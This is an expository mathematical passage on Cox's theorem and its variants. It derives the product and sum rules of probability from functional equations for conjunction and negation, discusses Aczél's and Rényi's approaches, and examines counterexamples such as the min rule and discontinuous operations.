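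For this to work, c must not be the identity. Couceiro and Marichal show that at most one point can satisfy e∘e = e. If d and e both did, then d∘e = (d∘d)∘e = d∘(d∘e), and cancelling d gives e = d∘e. By the same reasoning d = d∘e, so d = e. An interval of positive length has more than one point, so we can choose c with c∘c different from c. If c∘c is larger than c, then combining with c raises every point x. The sequence x, x∘c, x∘c∘c and so on can't have a limit inside the interval, for the same reason that the powers of c had no limit above b in the earlier proof, so the interval is open at the top. If c∘c is smaller than c, the sequence falls and the interval is open at the bottom. This shows, without using a generator, why the theorem can't apply to a closed, bounded interval.

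We now use the intermediate value theorem in place of roots. Suppose the measure of x jumped over some fraction (p − q)/k as x increased. Then k copies of x combined with q copies of c would be less than p copies of c on one side of the jump and at least p copies of c on the other. By continuity, the two amounts would be equal at some x, and the measure of that x would be (p − q)/k, which contradicts the assumption that the measure skips this value.

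Candeal and colleagues start with an ordered set, not necessarily of numbers, that has no gaps or jumps and lacks either a least or a greatest element. They show that real numbers can represent its order if and only if there is a continuous, associative and cancellative operation on the set. The main step, for operations in which combining raises the result, is that if x is below y, then for some n, combining n + 1 copies of x gives less than combining n copies of y. Cox assumed that plausibilities are real numbers. By this theorem, someone who only ranked propositions as more or less credible could get the numbers from the ranking, if the ranking had no gaps and "and" acted on it in the right way. This is still a strong condition, since the ranking would need infinitely many grades.

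### Cox's proof by differentiation

Cox's own proof is much shorter than any of these, but it needs F to have derivatives. Write F₁ and F₂ for the rates at which F changes with its first and second arguments, and let u = F(x,y) and v = F(y,z). The associativity equation is then F(x,v) = F(u,z). Cox differentiates it with respect to x and with respect to y:

F₁(x,v) = F₁(u,z) F₁(x,y)

F₂(x,v) F₁(y,z) = F₁(u,z) F₂(x,y).

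Dividing the lower equation by the upper one removes F₁(u,z). With G for the ratio F₂/F₁, the result is

G(x,v) F₁(y,z) = G(x,y),

and multiplying both sides by G(y,z) gives

G(x,v) F₂(y,z) = G(x,y) G(y,z).

If we differentiate G(x,v) F₁(y,z) with respect to z, we get the same expression as when we differentiate G(x,v) F₂(y,z) with respect to y. This step uses second derivatives of F, and it requires that the order of differentiation make no difference. But G(x,v) F₁(y,z) equals G(x,y), which doesn't contain z, so both derivatives are zero. Therefore G(x,y) G(y,z) doesn't change with y. For y to cancel from this product, G must have the form

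G(x,y) = a H(x)/H(y)

for some constant a and some function H.

Substituting this back gives F₁(y,z) = H(v)/H(y) and F₂(y,z) = a H(v)/H(z). For small changes in y and z, this means that

dv/H(v) = dy/H(y) + a dz/H(z).

Let g be the integral of 1/H. Then g(F(y,z)) = g(y) + a g(z), apart from a constant of integration that we can remove by shifting g. Applying this rule to both sides of the associativity equation gives g(x) + a g(y) + a g(z) on one side and g(x) + a g(y) + a² g(z) on the other. So a = a², and a is 1 or 0. Cox goes straight to a = 1. In the 2008 lectures, Caticha also mentions a = 0, for which F(x,y) = x, and discards it as useless for inference. This case is also excluded if F is strictly increasing in its second argument.

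Caticha's version of the proof starts the integrals at the plausibility value 0, which is safe only if 0 lies inside the scale. For ordinary multiplication, G(x,y) = x/y, which is infinite at y = 0. Starting at any point strictly between b and t avoids the problem.

When F has derivatives, Cox's method is the quickest way to find its generator. For xy/(x + y − xy), the partial derivatives with respect to x and y are y² and x², each divided by (x + y − xy)². So G(x,y) = x²/y² and H(x) = x². The integral of 1/x² is −1/x, and adding 1 to make certainty zero gives 1 − 1/x again. The odds rule xy/(1 + x + y) has H(x) = x(1 + x), and the integral of 1/H is the logarithm of x/(1 + x). Taking the exponential gives back the rescaling x/(1 + x).

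But whether F has derivatives depends on the scale. Suppose someone reasons with ordinary probabilities but reports them on a scale that stretches the low ones. A probability p of at most 1/4 becomes 2p, and a higher one becomes (2p + 1)/3. Both formulas give 1/2 at p = 1/4, and certainty is still 1. Because the underlying rule is multiplication, the conjunction function F for the reported numbers is continuous, strictly increasing and associative, but it has a kink. If we hold the second input at 3/4, which stands for a probability of 5/8, the slope of F in its first input jumps from 5/8 to 15/8 at 1/2. Cox's proof doesn't apply because F has no derivative there, but Aczél's theorem does, and the rescaling it provides takes the reported numbers back to the original probabilities, or to a power of them.

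By contrast, every continuous rescaling preserves continuity and strict increase. Cox wanted principles that hold however we choose to measure plausibility, and by that standard differentiability is the wrong kind of condition to put on F. The example also weakens Jaynes's claim that non-differentiable functions would offend common sense, because a non-differentiable F may just be the product rule on a scale with a kink.

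## From the solution to the product and sum rules

Since w = exp(g) turns the conjunction function F into multiplication, the rescaled plausibilities obey the product rule:

w(A and B|X) = w(A|B,X) × w(B|X),

where w(A|X) is short for the rescaled plausibility w((A|X)).

Certainty has w = 1, because joining a tautology to a proposition doesn't change its plausibility. As the plausibility approaches b, g falls without limit, so w approaches 0. We set w(b) = 0 so that the product rule also covers impossible propositions. Van Horn gives a different argument that w can't level off above 0. If it levelled off at 0.25, a proposition with w = 0.4 and another with w = 0.4 given the first would have a conjunction with w = 0.16, which would make the conjunction less plausible than an impossibility.

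In *The Quantitative Rules*, Jaynes also considers a w that decreases as plausibility increases, which results from a negative multiple of g. This w falls from infinity for impossibility to 1 for certainty. Its reciprocal rises from 0 to 1 and satisfies the same product rule, so Jaynes adopts the increasing version by convention, without loss of generality.

We still have to choose a positive power of w. Each one runs from 0 to 1 and comes from the same F, so further reasoning about "and" cannot determine which to use.

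The rule also requires (A|B,X) to be defined. Cox excludes self-contradictory hypotheses, so (A|B,X) is undefined when B is impossible given X, although "A and B" is still impossible. He allows hypotheses that are merely false and thought them often worth considering.

### Bayes's theorem

"A and B" is the same proposition as "B and A", so we can apply the product rule in either order:

w(A|B,X) × w(B|X) = w(B|A,X) × w(A|X).

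Dividing by w(B|X) gives Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising the plausibility of A on learning B:

w(A|B,X) = w(A|X) × w(B|A,X) / w(B|X).

In the urn with three red balls and two white ones, let A be "the first ball is red" and B "the second ball is red". Suppose you see only the second ball, and it is red. On the probability scale, A has the value 3/5, B given A has 1/2, and B has 3/5, so the probability that the first ball was red is now 3/5 × 1/2 ÷ 3/5 = 1/2. If we square all the probabilities, the same formula gives 0.36 × 0.25 ÷ 0.36 = 0.25, which is the square of 1/2. Bayes's theorem therefore holds on every power of the probability scale, without any assumption about negation.

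Cox writes Bayes' theorem as w(A|B,X) / w(A|X) = w(B|A,X) / w(B|X). Learning B therefore multiplies w for A by the same factor by which learning A multiplies w for B. If B is irrelevant to A, this factor is 1, so A is also irrelevant to B. Raising w to a different power changes the factor unless it is 1, so irrelevance doesn't depend on which of these scales we use.

To use the theorem we usually need more than the product rule. We know directly from the urn that the second ball is red with probability 1/2 if the first was red and 3/4 if it was white. To get the overall probability of 3/5, we have to add the two cases, 3/5 × 1/2 + 2/5 × 3/4, and we have not yet derived a rule that lets us add them.

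### Two equations for negation

From here on, all plausibilities are on the w scale, so F is multiplication, t is 1 and b is 0. The letters x and y stand for numbers on this scale. Suppose that the plausibility of A determines that of "not A" through the negation function S, so that S(w(A|X)) = w(not A|X).

"Not not A" is A, so

S(S(x)) = x.

Van Horn assumes only that S never increases, and the double-negation equation S(S(x)) = x then implies that S is strictly decreasing and continuous. S can't take the same value at two different points, because applying S again would have to return both. It can't jump either, because a jump would skip some values, and S takes every value x at the point S(x).

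Many functions pass this test, for example S(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + x), which falls from 1 to 0 and is its own inverse. We get a much stronger condition by finding the plausibility of "B without A" (B is true and A is false) in two ways. Let y = w(B|X) and x = w(A and B|X), so that w(A|B,X) = x/y by the product rule.

One way is to start from B. Given B, "not A" has the value S(x/y), so "B without A" has the value y × S(x/y).

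The other way is to start from C, the proposition that A and B are not both true. Its value is S(x). If B is false, C is certainly true, so "not B and C" is just "not B", with the value S(y). By the product rule, "not B" given C therefore has the value S(y)/S(x), and B given C has the value S(S(y)/S(x)). But "B and C" is "B without A", so its value is S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x)). The two results must agree:

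y × S(x/y) = S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x)).

In the urn, with B for a red first ball and A for a red second ball, y is 3/5 and x is 3/10. Starting from B, the probability of a red ball followed by a white one is 3/5 × 1/2 = 3/10. Starting from C, which has probability 7/10, the first ball is white with probability (2/5)/(7/10) = 4/7 and red with probability 3/7. The product 7/10 × 3/7 is also 3/10. With the function (1 − x)/(1 + x) in place of 1 − x, the two results can differ slightly. For y = 1/2 and x = 1/4, starting from B gives 1/6 and starting from C gives 6/35.

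Van Horn's derivation is slightly longer and ends in the same equation. Cox and Jaynes reach it in a more symmetrical form, by taking two propositions A and B of which at least one must be true. Let their values be x and y. Given A, "not B" has the value S(y)/x, so "A and B" has the value x × S(S(y)/x). Exchanging A and B gives

x × S(S(y)/x) = y × S(S(x)/y).

Replacing x by S(x) and using the double-negation equation turns this equation into the earlier form. Jaynes points out that setting y = 1 in it also gives the double-negation equation.

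Halpern finds it hard to see this scaling condition as a natural requirement, and notes that hardly anyone who discusses Cox's theorem mentions it. People would certainly not propose it on reflection. But wherever there are propositions with the values x and y, the condition follows from the existence of F and S, so it is not an extra intuition about belief. Halpern's objection is stronger for values that no propositions have, because there Cox assumed the equation.

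### The sum rule

The solutions are S(x) = (1 − x^m)^(1/m), one for each positive number m. In other words,

w(A|X)^m + w(not A|X)^m = 1.

Cox proved this by differentiating the symmetrical equation. Write u = S(y)/x and v = S(x)/y, so that the equation is x S(u) = y S(v). Differentiating it with respect to y, with respect to x, and with respect to both gives

S′(u) S′(y) = S(v) − v S′(v)

S(u) − u S′(u) = S′(v) S′(x)

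u S″(u) S′(y)/x = v S″(v) S′(x)/y.

Multiplying the last line by x S(u) = y S(v) removes the x and y that stand alone, and the other two lines let us replace S′(y) and S′(x). What remains is

u S″(u) S(u) / [S′(u) (u S′(u) − S(u))] = the same expression in v.

Since u and v can vary independently, both sides equal a constant c. So for every x,

S″(x)/S′(x) = c (S′(x)/S(x) − 1/x).

Integrating once gives S′ = k (S/x)^c, where k is a constant. Integrating again gives S^m = k x^m + b, where m = 1 − c and b is a constant. Since S(0) = 1 and S(1) = 0, m must be positive, b = 1 and k = −1.

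This proof assumes that S is twice differentiable. Differentiability was a poor condition to put on F because it depended on the scale, but that objection is weaker for S because w has already fixed the scale up to a power. The assumption is also unnecessary. Van Horn uses a proof by the logician J. B. Paris that requires only a continuous, strictly decreasing S, and Jaynes credits Aczél with a solution that also avoids derivatives.

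The exponent m depends on a single judgement. Because S is continuous and falls from 1 to 0, exactly one plausibility a is equal to that of its own negation. It is the plausibility of heads for a coin that we have no reason to think favours either side. At this even point the sum rule becomes 2 × w(a)^m = 1, so

m = −log 2 / log w(a).

Now let p = w^m. Then p(a) = 1/2, and for all propositions

p(A and B|X) = p(A|B,X) × p(B|X)

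p(A|X) + p(not A|X) = 1.

Starting with a different w, for example its square, would halve m and give the same p, which is why Jaynes calls the value of m irrelevant. The sum rule requires X to be consistent, since contradictory information would make both A and "not A" certain.

From these two rules we get the rule for "or". "A or B" is the negation of "not A and not B", so

p(A or B|X) = 1 − p(not A|X) × p(not B|not A,X)

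= 1 − p(not A|X) × (1 − p(B|not A,X))

= p(A|X) + p(not A and B|X)

= p(A|X) + p(B|X) − p(A and B|X).

For the urn, the probability of at least one red ball in two draws is 3/5 + 3/5 − 3/10 = 9/10. If A and B exclude each other, the last term is zero and the probabilities add. Cox then considers n mutually exclusive, equally probable propositions, one of which must be true. Their probabilities add up to 1, so each has probability 1/n, and a disjunction of k of them has probability k/n. We used this rule when we counted 6 red pairs among 20 possible draws, and it now follows from the rules for plausibility.

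### A scale on which negation is not 1 − x

The operation F(x,y) = xy/(x + y − xy) on the scale (0, 1] has w(x) = exp(1 − 1/x). Suppose that someone who reasons with this F gives a fair coin the plausibility 1/2 of landing heads. Then w(1/2) = exp(−1), so m = log 2, and

p(x) = 2^(1 − 1/x).

A plausibility of 1/3 therefore stands for the probability 2^(−2) = 1/4. This is the correct probability of heads on two independent tosses, to which this person assigns plausibility F(1/2,1/2) = 1/3. The negation, "not both heads", has probability 3/4, so its plausibility s satisfies 2^(1 − 1/s) = 3/4, which gives s of about 0.707.

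The rule S(x) = 1 − x would give 2/3 instead. It looks like the obvious rule for negation, since the scale runs from 0 to 1 and its even point is 1/2, but it contradicts this F. For two tosses of the coin, the direct calculation gives "heads, then tails" a plausibility of F(1/2,1/2) = 1/3. A second calculation starts from "not both heads", which has plausibility 2/3 if S(x) = 1 − x. Tails on the first toss has plausibility 1/2 and rules out two heads, so its plausibility q given "not both heads" must satisfy F(q,2/3) = 1/2, which makes q equal to 2/3. Heads on the first toss then has plausibility 1/3 given "not both heads", and "heads, then tails" has plausibility F(1/3,2/3) = 2/7. With the negation rule that gives 0.707, both calculations give 1/3.

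Associativity alone does not supply the sum rule. This F is associative, continuous and strictly increasing, and its product rule holds on the w scale, yet pairing it with some negation functions makes the system inconsistent. According to Halpern, Cox's 1978 account required S(x) = 1 − x, which avoids the functional equations for S but makes the theorem less compelling. The coin example shows that such a requirement restricts the choice of scale, and that F has to fit it.

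Plausibilities that satisfy S(x) = 1 − x aren't necessarily probabilities either. Suppose a plausibility x corresponds to the probability 3x² − 2x³. This function rises from 0 to 1, and its values at x and 1 − x add up to 1, so the plausibilities of A and "not A" also add up to 1. But on this scale, two heads in a row from a fair coin have a plausibility of about 0.326, not 1/4.

### Rényi's axioms

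Cox first derived a rule for "and", then a rule for negation consistent with it. Aczél's 1966 book contains a derivation that begins with "or" and reaches the product rule last. This derivation generalises a set of axioms by the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi, which *Axioms for Conditional Probability Spaces* (Csorgo, 1961) presents in detail.

In the standard axioms, which A. N. Kolmogorov published in 1933, every event has a probability, the probability of the whole space is 1, and p(A|B) is by definition p(A and B)/p(B). The product rule is then true by definition. Rényi instead takes the conditional probability p(A|V) as basic, where V belongs to a collection of allowed conditions, and requires three things:

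- p(A|V) is never negative, and p(V|V) = 1.
- Under any one condition V, the probabilities of events that exclude each other add up, even for an infinite sequence of events.
- p(A|B and V) × p(B|V) = p(A and B|V), whenever both V and "B and V" are allowed conditions.

The impossible event can't be an allowed condition. It would have probability 1 given itself, like every condition, and also probability 0, like every impossible event.

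Rényi made the change because some problems have no finite total to divide by. In Kolmogorov's theory, for example, no probability distribution makes all integers equally probable. Under Rényi's axioms we can let the allowed conditions be the finite, non-empty sets of integers and compute every probability by counting. Given that the number lies between 1 and 10, it is even with probability 1/2. Given that it is also even, it is a multiple of 4 with probability 2/5. The product is 1/5, which agrees with counting directly, since two of the ten numbers, 4 and 8, are multiples of 4.

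Such infinite totals also occur in Bayesian statistics, where people often start from an improper prior, a prior distribution that spreads evenly over an unlimited range. In *Conditional probability and improper priors*, Taraldsen and Lindqvist (2016) build a theory for these priors that treats two measures as the same if one is a constant multiple of the other, since the constant cancels from every conditional probability. They prove that this theory is equivalent to a theory of conditional probability spaces like Rényi's. A framework in which every probability has a condition also suits degrees of plausibility, because (A|X) always refers to some information X.

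### From "or" to the product rule

Aczél keeps the form of Rényi's axioms but replaces addition and multiplication by unknown functions. The value (A|V) lies between b for impossibility and t for certainty, and b and t are the same under every condition. For "and", (A and B|V) = F((A|B,V), (B|V)). Nothing is assumed about F, not even that it is continuous or increasing. For exclusive A and B, (A or B|V) = G((A|V), (B|V)), where G must be continuous and strictly increasing but may differ from one condition to another. Only finitely many exclusive events are involved.

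Two facts about "or" give the equations. "(A or B) or C" means the same as "A or (B or C)", so G is associative. And "(A or B) and C" means the same as "(A and C) or (B and C)". With x = (A|C,V), y = (B|C,V) and z = (C|V), working out both sides gives

F(G(x,y), z) = G(F(x,z), F(y,z)).

So F distributes over G, as multiplication distributes over addition. The G on the left is for the condition "C and V", and the G on the right is for V alone. Aczél sets z = t. Since F(x,t) = x, the two Gs must be the same function, so adding C to the condition does not change G.

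To show that G is the same for all conditions, Aczél assumes that the allowed conditions are connected. This means that a chain of allowed conditions runs between any two of them, and that joining each condition in the chain to the next with "and" gives another allowed condition. G then stays the same along the chain. The finite sets of integers are connected, for example, because the union of two sets overlaps with both.

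G is now a single associative operation with identity b, since adding an impossible alternative changes nothing. We want a generator h with h(G(x,y)) = h(x) + h(y), but a sum can exceed the top of the scale (0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5), a problem that did not arise for "and" because a conjunction always stays on the scale. The theorem for F assumed that results stay in the interval, so it could not apply to an interval that includes both its ends.

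Aczél defines G for every pair of values on the scale. If G is ordinary addition, 0.7 and 0.8 give 1.5, which no proposition can have as its plausibility. This causes no problem, because two exclusive propositions can't have plausibilities 0.7 and 0.8. We can also build the generator without leaving the scale. We divide certainty into n exclusive, equally plausible parts, like the faces of a fair n-sided die, and let h be m/n for a disjunction of m of them. Since m is never greater than n, no sum exceeds t. These fractions play the same role as the fractional powers of c in the proof for F. They add, they are dense, and continuity extends h to the points between them.

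A generator is unique up to a constant factor, which is only a choice of unit, and h(t) = 1 fixes it. In Cox's order the remaining freedom was a power, and we needed the even point to remove it. The sum rule also needs no separate assumption about negation. A and "not A" exclude each other and one of them is certainly true, so h(A|V) + h(not A|V) = 1.

The last step is to find F. On the h scale G is addition, and the distributive equation becomes

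F(x + y, z) = F(x,z) + F(y,z), for x + y at most 1.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had already dealt with this equation in 1949, but he assumed from the start that the probabilities of exclusive events add, and derived only the product rule. *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern, 1999) sets out the proof. Setting x = 0 shows that F(0,z) = 0. If F is differentiable in x, its slope at any x is the limit of F(y,z)/y as y approaches zero, which doesn't depend on x, so F(x,z) = x × F(1,z). Since "C and C" is C, F(1,z) = z, and therefore F(x,z) = xz.

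Reichenbach remarked that the derivative is not needed. No plausibility on the h scale is below 0, so F(x + y, z) is at least F(x,z), and F can't decrease as x increases. Adding n equal parts shows that F(m/n, z) = (m/n) × z for every fraction m/n up to 1. Any other x lies between fractions as close to it as we like, so F(x,z) must equal xz.

This completes Aczél's Theorem 1. Suppose that the plausibilities take all values between b and t and that the conditions are connected. Then these premises, with a continuous, strictly increasing G, are necessary and sufficient for there to be a continuous, strictly increasing h, with h(b) = 0 and h(t) = 1, that turns plausibilities into conditional probabilities obeying Rényi's axioms for finitely many events. The derivation applies its equations to all values on the scale, and Halpern doubts that assuming the plausibilities take all these values is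 enough to justify this.

Under Theorem 2, conditions that are not connected fall into separate connected groups, each with its own rescaling. Suppose that every allowed condition concerns either a patient in Oslo or a patient in Lima, but none covers both. A doctor could report probabilities for Oslo and the squares of probabilities for Lima. F is multiplication in both cities, but G is x + y in Oslo and (√x + √y)² in Lima, so the Lima reports must be rescaled by a square root to recover the probabilities, while the Oslo reports need no rescaling. If we also allow the condition "the patient is in Oslo or in Lima", the two groups become one, and the doctor's reports break the rule that G is the same throughout.

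Cox's argument excluded the weakest-link formula, F(x,y) = min(x,y), only by requiring F to be strictly increasing. Aczél's route drops that requirement but still excludes the formula. Let C be a rare event with plausibility z, unrelated to the toss of a fair coin. The formula gives "C and heads" and "C and tails" plausibility z each. Together they make up C, so G(z,z) = z. This is a contradiction, because G is strictly increasing and G(z,b) = z, so G(z,z) must be greater than z.

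Defenders of the weakest-link formula can reply by taking the larger of two plausibilities for "or". The two formulas are consistent because the minimum distributes over the maximum. But a further exclusive possibility then does not raise the overall plausibility unless it is more plausible than each of those already counted. For example, buying a hundred lottery tickets would make winning no more plausible than buying one.

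## Checking continuity, strict increase and the interval

The weakest-link formula, F(x,y) = min(x,y), meets every condition in Aczél's theorem except strict increase. Other operations fail only continuity, or fail only the interval condition because their values leave gaps in the scale. These examples are the best way to see what each condition requires of a believer.

### Strict increase and the weakest link

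Suppose new information makes A more plausible given B, without changing the plausibility of B. Van Horn thinks that "A and B" surely must not become less plausible. Strict increase is the stronger condition that "A and B" must become more plausible, unless B is impossible. Van Horn reports that many people find this intuitive but others disagree. Halpern attacks other parts of the argument but finds strict increase and continuity not too hard to justify.

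The weakest-link formula meets only the weaker demand, but the rules for "and" and "not" alone don't exclude it. Halpern describes an example by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade from possibility theory, a rival account of belief, that combines F(x,y) = min(x,y) with S(x) = 1 − x. The same two rules hold in a smaller example, where a car won't start for exactly one of three reasons: a flat battery, an empty tank or a broken starter. Someone gives these plausibilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, and gives 0.8 to "battery or tank", 0.7 to "battery or starter" and 0.3 to "tank or starter". The plausibilities of each proposition and its negation add up to 1. If a test rules out the battery, the tank has 0.8 and the starter 0.2, and the formula fits: min(0.8, 0.3) = 0.3 for the tank and min(0.2, 0.3) = 0.2 for the starter. It also fits if a test rules out the tank (leaving the battery at 0.8 and the starter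 at 0.2) or the starter (leaving the battery at 0.7 and the tank at 0.3).

No rescaling turns these numbers into probabilities. "Tank or starter" has the same plausibility as "tank", and rescaling preserves ties. But the starter is a possible cause, so "tank or starter" must be more probable than "tank".

The example also has no disjunction function G. "Battery" has the value 0.7, "tank" 0.3, and "battery or tank" 0.8. "Tank or starter" also has 0.3, but "battery or tank or starter" is certain, so G(0.7, 0.3) would have to equal both 0.8 and 1. Halpern credits Dubois and Prade with pointing out that their example has no G either, so Aczél's derivation from "or" excludes it without any condition on F.

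Paul Snow draws a more general lesson in a mailing-list message announcing *The Reasonableness of Possibility from the Perspective of Cox*. He argues that the theorem "confers no monopoly" of reasonableness on orthodox Bayesian methods, because what he calls linear possibility measures also satisfy the equations in Cox's theorem. D'Ambrosio (2002) explains in another mailing-list message that "linear" means all the elementary cases have different values, as the three causes do here.

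The weakest-link formula handles new information badly. Ruling out the battery, by far the most plausible cause, leaves the starter's plausibility unchanged at 0.2. This happens whenever "A and B" is less plausible than B, because the solution of min(q, (B|X)) = (A and B|X) is then q = (A and B|X), which does not depend on the plausibility of B. Xiang, Beddoes and Poole (2013), in *Can Uncertainty Management Be Realized In A Finite Totally Ordered Probability Algebra?*, call this denominator-indifference, since B is the denominator in Bayes's theorem. If "A and B" is as plausible as B, the equation allows every q from (B|X) up to certainty. In the car example, F allows any value from 0.3 to 1 for the tank once the battery is ruled out, and only the negation rule fixes it at 0.8.

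Betting gives a better argument for strict increase than intuitions about conjunctions do. Suppose B has plausibility 0.3 and, given B, A has plausibility 0.9 and C has 0.4. The weakest-link formula assigns 0.3 to both "A and B" and "C and B". Now suppose someone with these plausibilities can bet on either conjunction for the same prize. If B is false, both bets lose. If B is true, that person considers the first more likely to win. It is hard to see why the two should then count as equally good bets. A defender of the formula can reply that plausibility is a coarse grading, so ties needn't mean indifference between bets. But then the plausibilities of the conjunctions don't fully determine which bet to prefer. However, the betting argument brings in choice, which Cox's derivation was meant to do without.

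### All the continuous rules for "and"

If we give up strict increase but keep continuity, we can still list every possible F. In *The Cox Theorem*, Dupré and Tipler remark that the associativity step is essentially a result of topological semigroup theory, and the list comes from that field. Paul Mostert and Allen Shields published it in 1957. Marichal states it as follows. Let F be continuous and associative on the closed scale [b, t], with F(x,t) = F(t,x) = x and F(x,b) = F(b,x) = b. Then F has one of three forms:

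- F(x,y) = min(x,y).
- F(x,y) = g⁻¹(max(g(x) + g(y), g(b))), where g is continuous and strictly increasing, g(t) = 0, and g(b) is either a negative number or minus infinity.
- An ordinal sum: the scale contains separate blocks, F has the second form inside each block, and F(x,y) = min(x,y) for every other pair.

The theorem doesn't assume that F is nondecreasing, because the other conditions imply it. The list therefore includes every continuous triangular norm. A triangular norm is a symmetric, nondecreasing and associative operation on [0, 1] with 1 as its identity. Fuzzy logic uses triangular norms to define "and" for degrees of truth.

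The second form is Aczél's formula with a floor. If g(b) is minus infinity, the floor has no effect, and F is multiplication on another scale. If g(b) is finite, the rescaling 1 − g(x)/g(b) turns F into max(x + y − 1, 0), which is called truncated addition. C. H. Ling proved in 1965 that a continuous, nondecreasing and associative F with identity t has the second form exactly when F(x,x) < x for every x strictly between b and t.

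Under truncated addition, two propositions can each be possible while their conjunction is certainly false. For example, plausibilities of 0.6 and 0.3 add up to less than 1, so the conjunction gets 0. Similarly, if a machine has ten parts and each works with plausibility 0.9 given that the earlier ones do, then the first two both work with plausibility 0.8, the first three with 0.7, and all ten with 0, so the machine is certain to fail.

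Van Horn calls this kind of result undesirable, but a stronger objection is possible. If X makes "A and B" certainly false, then learning B shows that A is false, so A given B must also have plausibility b. Truncated addition can give "A and B" the value b even when A given B has 0.6. This contradicts the logic of "and" unless b also covers propositions that are merely very implausible. We therefore don't need strict increase to exclude the operation.

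So if F is continuous, satisfies the logic of "and", and never combines two possible propositions into an impossible one, then it is strictly increasing on (b, t] exactly when F(c,c) < c for every c strictly between b and t. By Ling's theorem this condition gives the second form, which is strictly increasing when it has no floor. Applied to belief, the condition is that if two unrelated propositions are equally plausible, and neither certain nor impossible, then both being true is less plausible than the first being true. For example, two heads in a row are less plausible than one. This is much easier to accept than a general claim about raising either input, though the weakest-link formula violates it at every c.

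An ordinal sum violates it only at some points. On the scale from 0 to 1, let

- F(x,y) = 2xy if x and y are both at most 1/2,
- F(x,y) = 1/2 + 2(x − 1/2)(y − 1/2) if both are at least 1/2,
- F(x,y) = min(x,y) otherwise.

Here F(1/2, 1/2) = 1/2. Combining 0.8 with 0.4 gives 0.4, and so does combining 0.99 with 0.4. If a message passes through several people, each of whom reports it correctly with plausibility 0.8 given that the earlier ones did, its plausibility is 0.8 after one person, 0.68 after two and 0.608 after three. It stays above 1/2 however long the chain is, so a message that has passed through a thousand people is still more plausible than a claim with plausibility 0.4.

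This operation also conflicts with negation. Take S(x) = 1 − x, and suppose B has plausibility 0.4 and A given B has 0.8. Then "A and B" has 0.4, and "B without A" has F(0.2, 0.4) = 0.16. We can also calculate "B without A" from "not both A and B", which has 0.6. "Not B" also has 0.6, so "not B" given "not both" must have a value q with F(q, 0.6) = 0.6. The only such q is 1, so B is impossible given "not both", and "B without A" gets 0 instead of 0.16. Other choices of S lead to the same conflict, because we can always pick a B so implausible that "not B" lies between 1/2 and 1. The weakest-link formula has no such conflict in the car example, so it is the more serious rival.

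Strict increase is an exact condition, and rounded judgements can't test it. Let

w(x) = (1 − 10^(−60x)) / (1 − 10^(−60)),

and let F be the operation that w turns into multiplication. F is strictly increasing, but F(x,y) is never more than about 0.005 below min(x,y). Someone who reasons with probabilities on this scale and reports them roughly will look like a weakest-link reasoner. Ling proved a similar result for truncated addition: strictly increasing operations come as close to it as we like. We therefore can't settle the question by observing how people combine plausibilities, and the case for strict increase has to rest on principle.

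If t need not be an identity, other associative operations are possible, such as the median of x, y and a fixed number like 0.5. This operation is continuous, symmetric and nondecreasing, and F(x,x) = x for every x. But it gives 0.5 for 0.2 and 0.9, which would make a conjunction more plausible than one of its parts. Another example is F(x,y) = x, which is strictly increasing in its first argument but does not depend on its second.

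### Continuity

Van Horn's case for continuity is that a slight change in belief shouldn't cause a jump. To see what the condition excludes, take the scale (−∞, 1]. We can write every number on it in exactly one way as −n + r, where n is 0, 1, 2, ... and r is in (0, 1]. For example, 0.5 has n = 0 and r = 0.5, while 0 has n = 1 and r = 1. For x = −n + r and y = −m + s, define

x∘y = −(n + m) + rs.

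The whole numbers add and the remainders multiply, so the operation is associative. Its identity is 1, which has n = 0 and r = 1. It is also strictly increasing. If we raise x without changing n, then r rises and so does rs. If we raise x so that n falls to a smaller whole number n′, the old result was at most −(n + m) + 1, which is at most −(n′ + m). The new result is greater than −(n′ + m).

But this operation has no generator. Repeatedly combining 0.5 with itself gives 0.25, 0.125 and so on. An increasing generator g would have g(0.5) < 0, because 0.5∘0.5 is below 0.5. Its value at the combination of k copies of 0.5 would be k × g(0.5), which is below g(0) for large enough k. That is impossible, because g is increasing and every such combination is above 0. The same argument with the signs reversed excludes a decreasing generator. Neither argument assumes that g is continuous, so even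 a discontinuous rescaling can't turn this operation into addition.

The operation jumps at 0. For x slightly above 0, x∘0.5 is x/2, which is close to 0, but 0∘0.5 is −0.5.

Someone could really hold this view. Suppose a person ranks claims first by how many miracles they require, and then ranks claims with the same count by their ordinary probability. This gives the scale above, with n as the number of miracles and r as the probability of the rest. A run of a thousand heads requires no miracle and has plausibility 0.5^1000. Any run of heads, however long, is therefore more plausible than a single miracle, which has plausibility 0.

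Van Horn's argument doesn't quite rule out this person's view, because they can deny that going from one miracle to an extremely unlikely run of heads is a slight change. The two are close only because of the choice of scale. If we write −2n + r instead, the plausibilities fill (0, 1], (−2, −1], (−4, −3] and so on, with gaps between them. The operation −2(n + m) + rs is continuous, strictly increasing and associative on this set, but it still has no generator. The only condition it violates is that the values form an interval, so continuity excludes the believer in miracles only when combined with that condition.

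Negation is a greater difficulty for this position. If ordinary claims obey the sum rule, then "that run of k heads did not happen" has plausibility 1 − 0.5^k. "That miracle did not happen" must be more plausible than this for every k, so its plausibility must be 1, and the miracle would be impossible after all.

### Recent work on jumps and weaker equations

Gergely Kiss built a milder discontinuous operation. Let f(t) = t for t between 1 and 1.5, and f(t) = t + 0.5 for t from 1.5 upwards, and define F(x,y) = f⁻¹(f(x) + f(y)) on the numbers greater than 1. The function f skips the values from 1.5 up to 2, but the sum of two of its values is always above 2, so F is always defined. For example, F(1.2, 1.4) = 2.1, because 1.2 + 1.4 = 2.6 and f⁻¹ subtracts 0.5. If we hold the first input at 1.2 and raise the second through 1.5, the result jumps from 2.2 to 2.7.

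This F still has a generator, the discontinuous function f. If plausibilities combined according to F, they would obey the product rule on another scale, but some values on that scale would be missing. No such scale exists for the belief in miracles.

Continuity is easier to prove for averages than for associative operations. Four numbers in a row can be combined by applying F to the first two, to the last two, and then to the two results. F is bisymmetric if swapping the two middle numbers never changes the outcome. In 2021 Burai, Kiss and Szokol proved that a symmetric, bisymmetric and strictly increasing operation with F(x,x) = x everywhere is automatically continuous. In the 2026 paper, Gergely Kiss shows that if F(x,x) = x at just two points, F is continuous on the whole segment between them. This doesn't help with "and", because a strictly increasing associative operation can have F(x,x)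 = x at one point at most, and for plausibilities that point is certainty. Kiss shows that one such point isn't enough, and lists as an open question how to describe all strictly increasing associative operations without assuming continuity.

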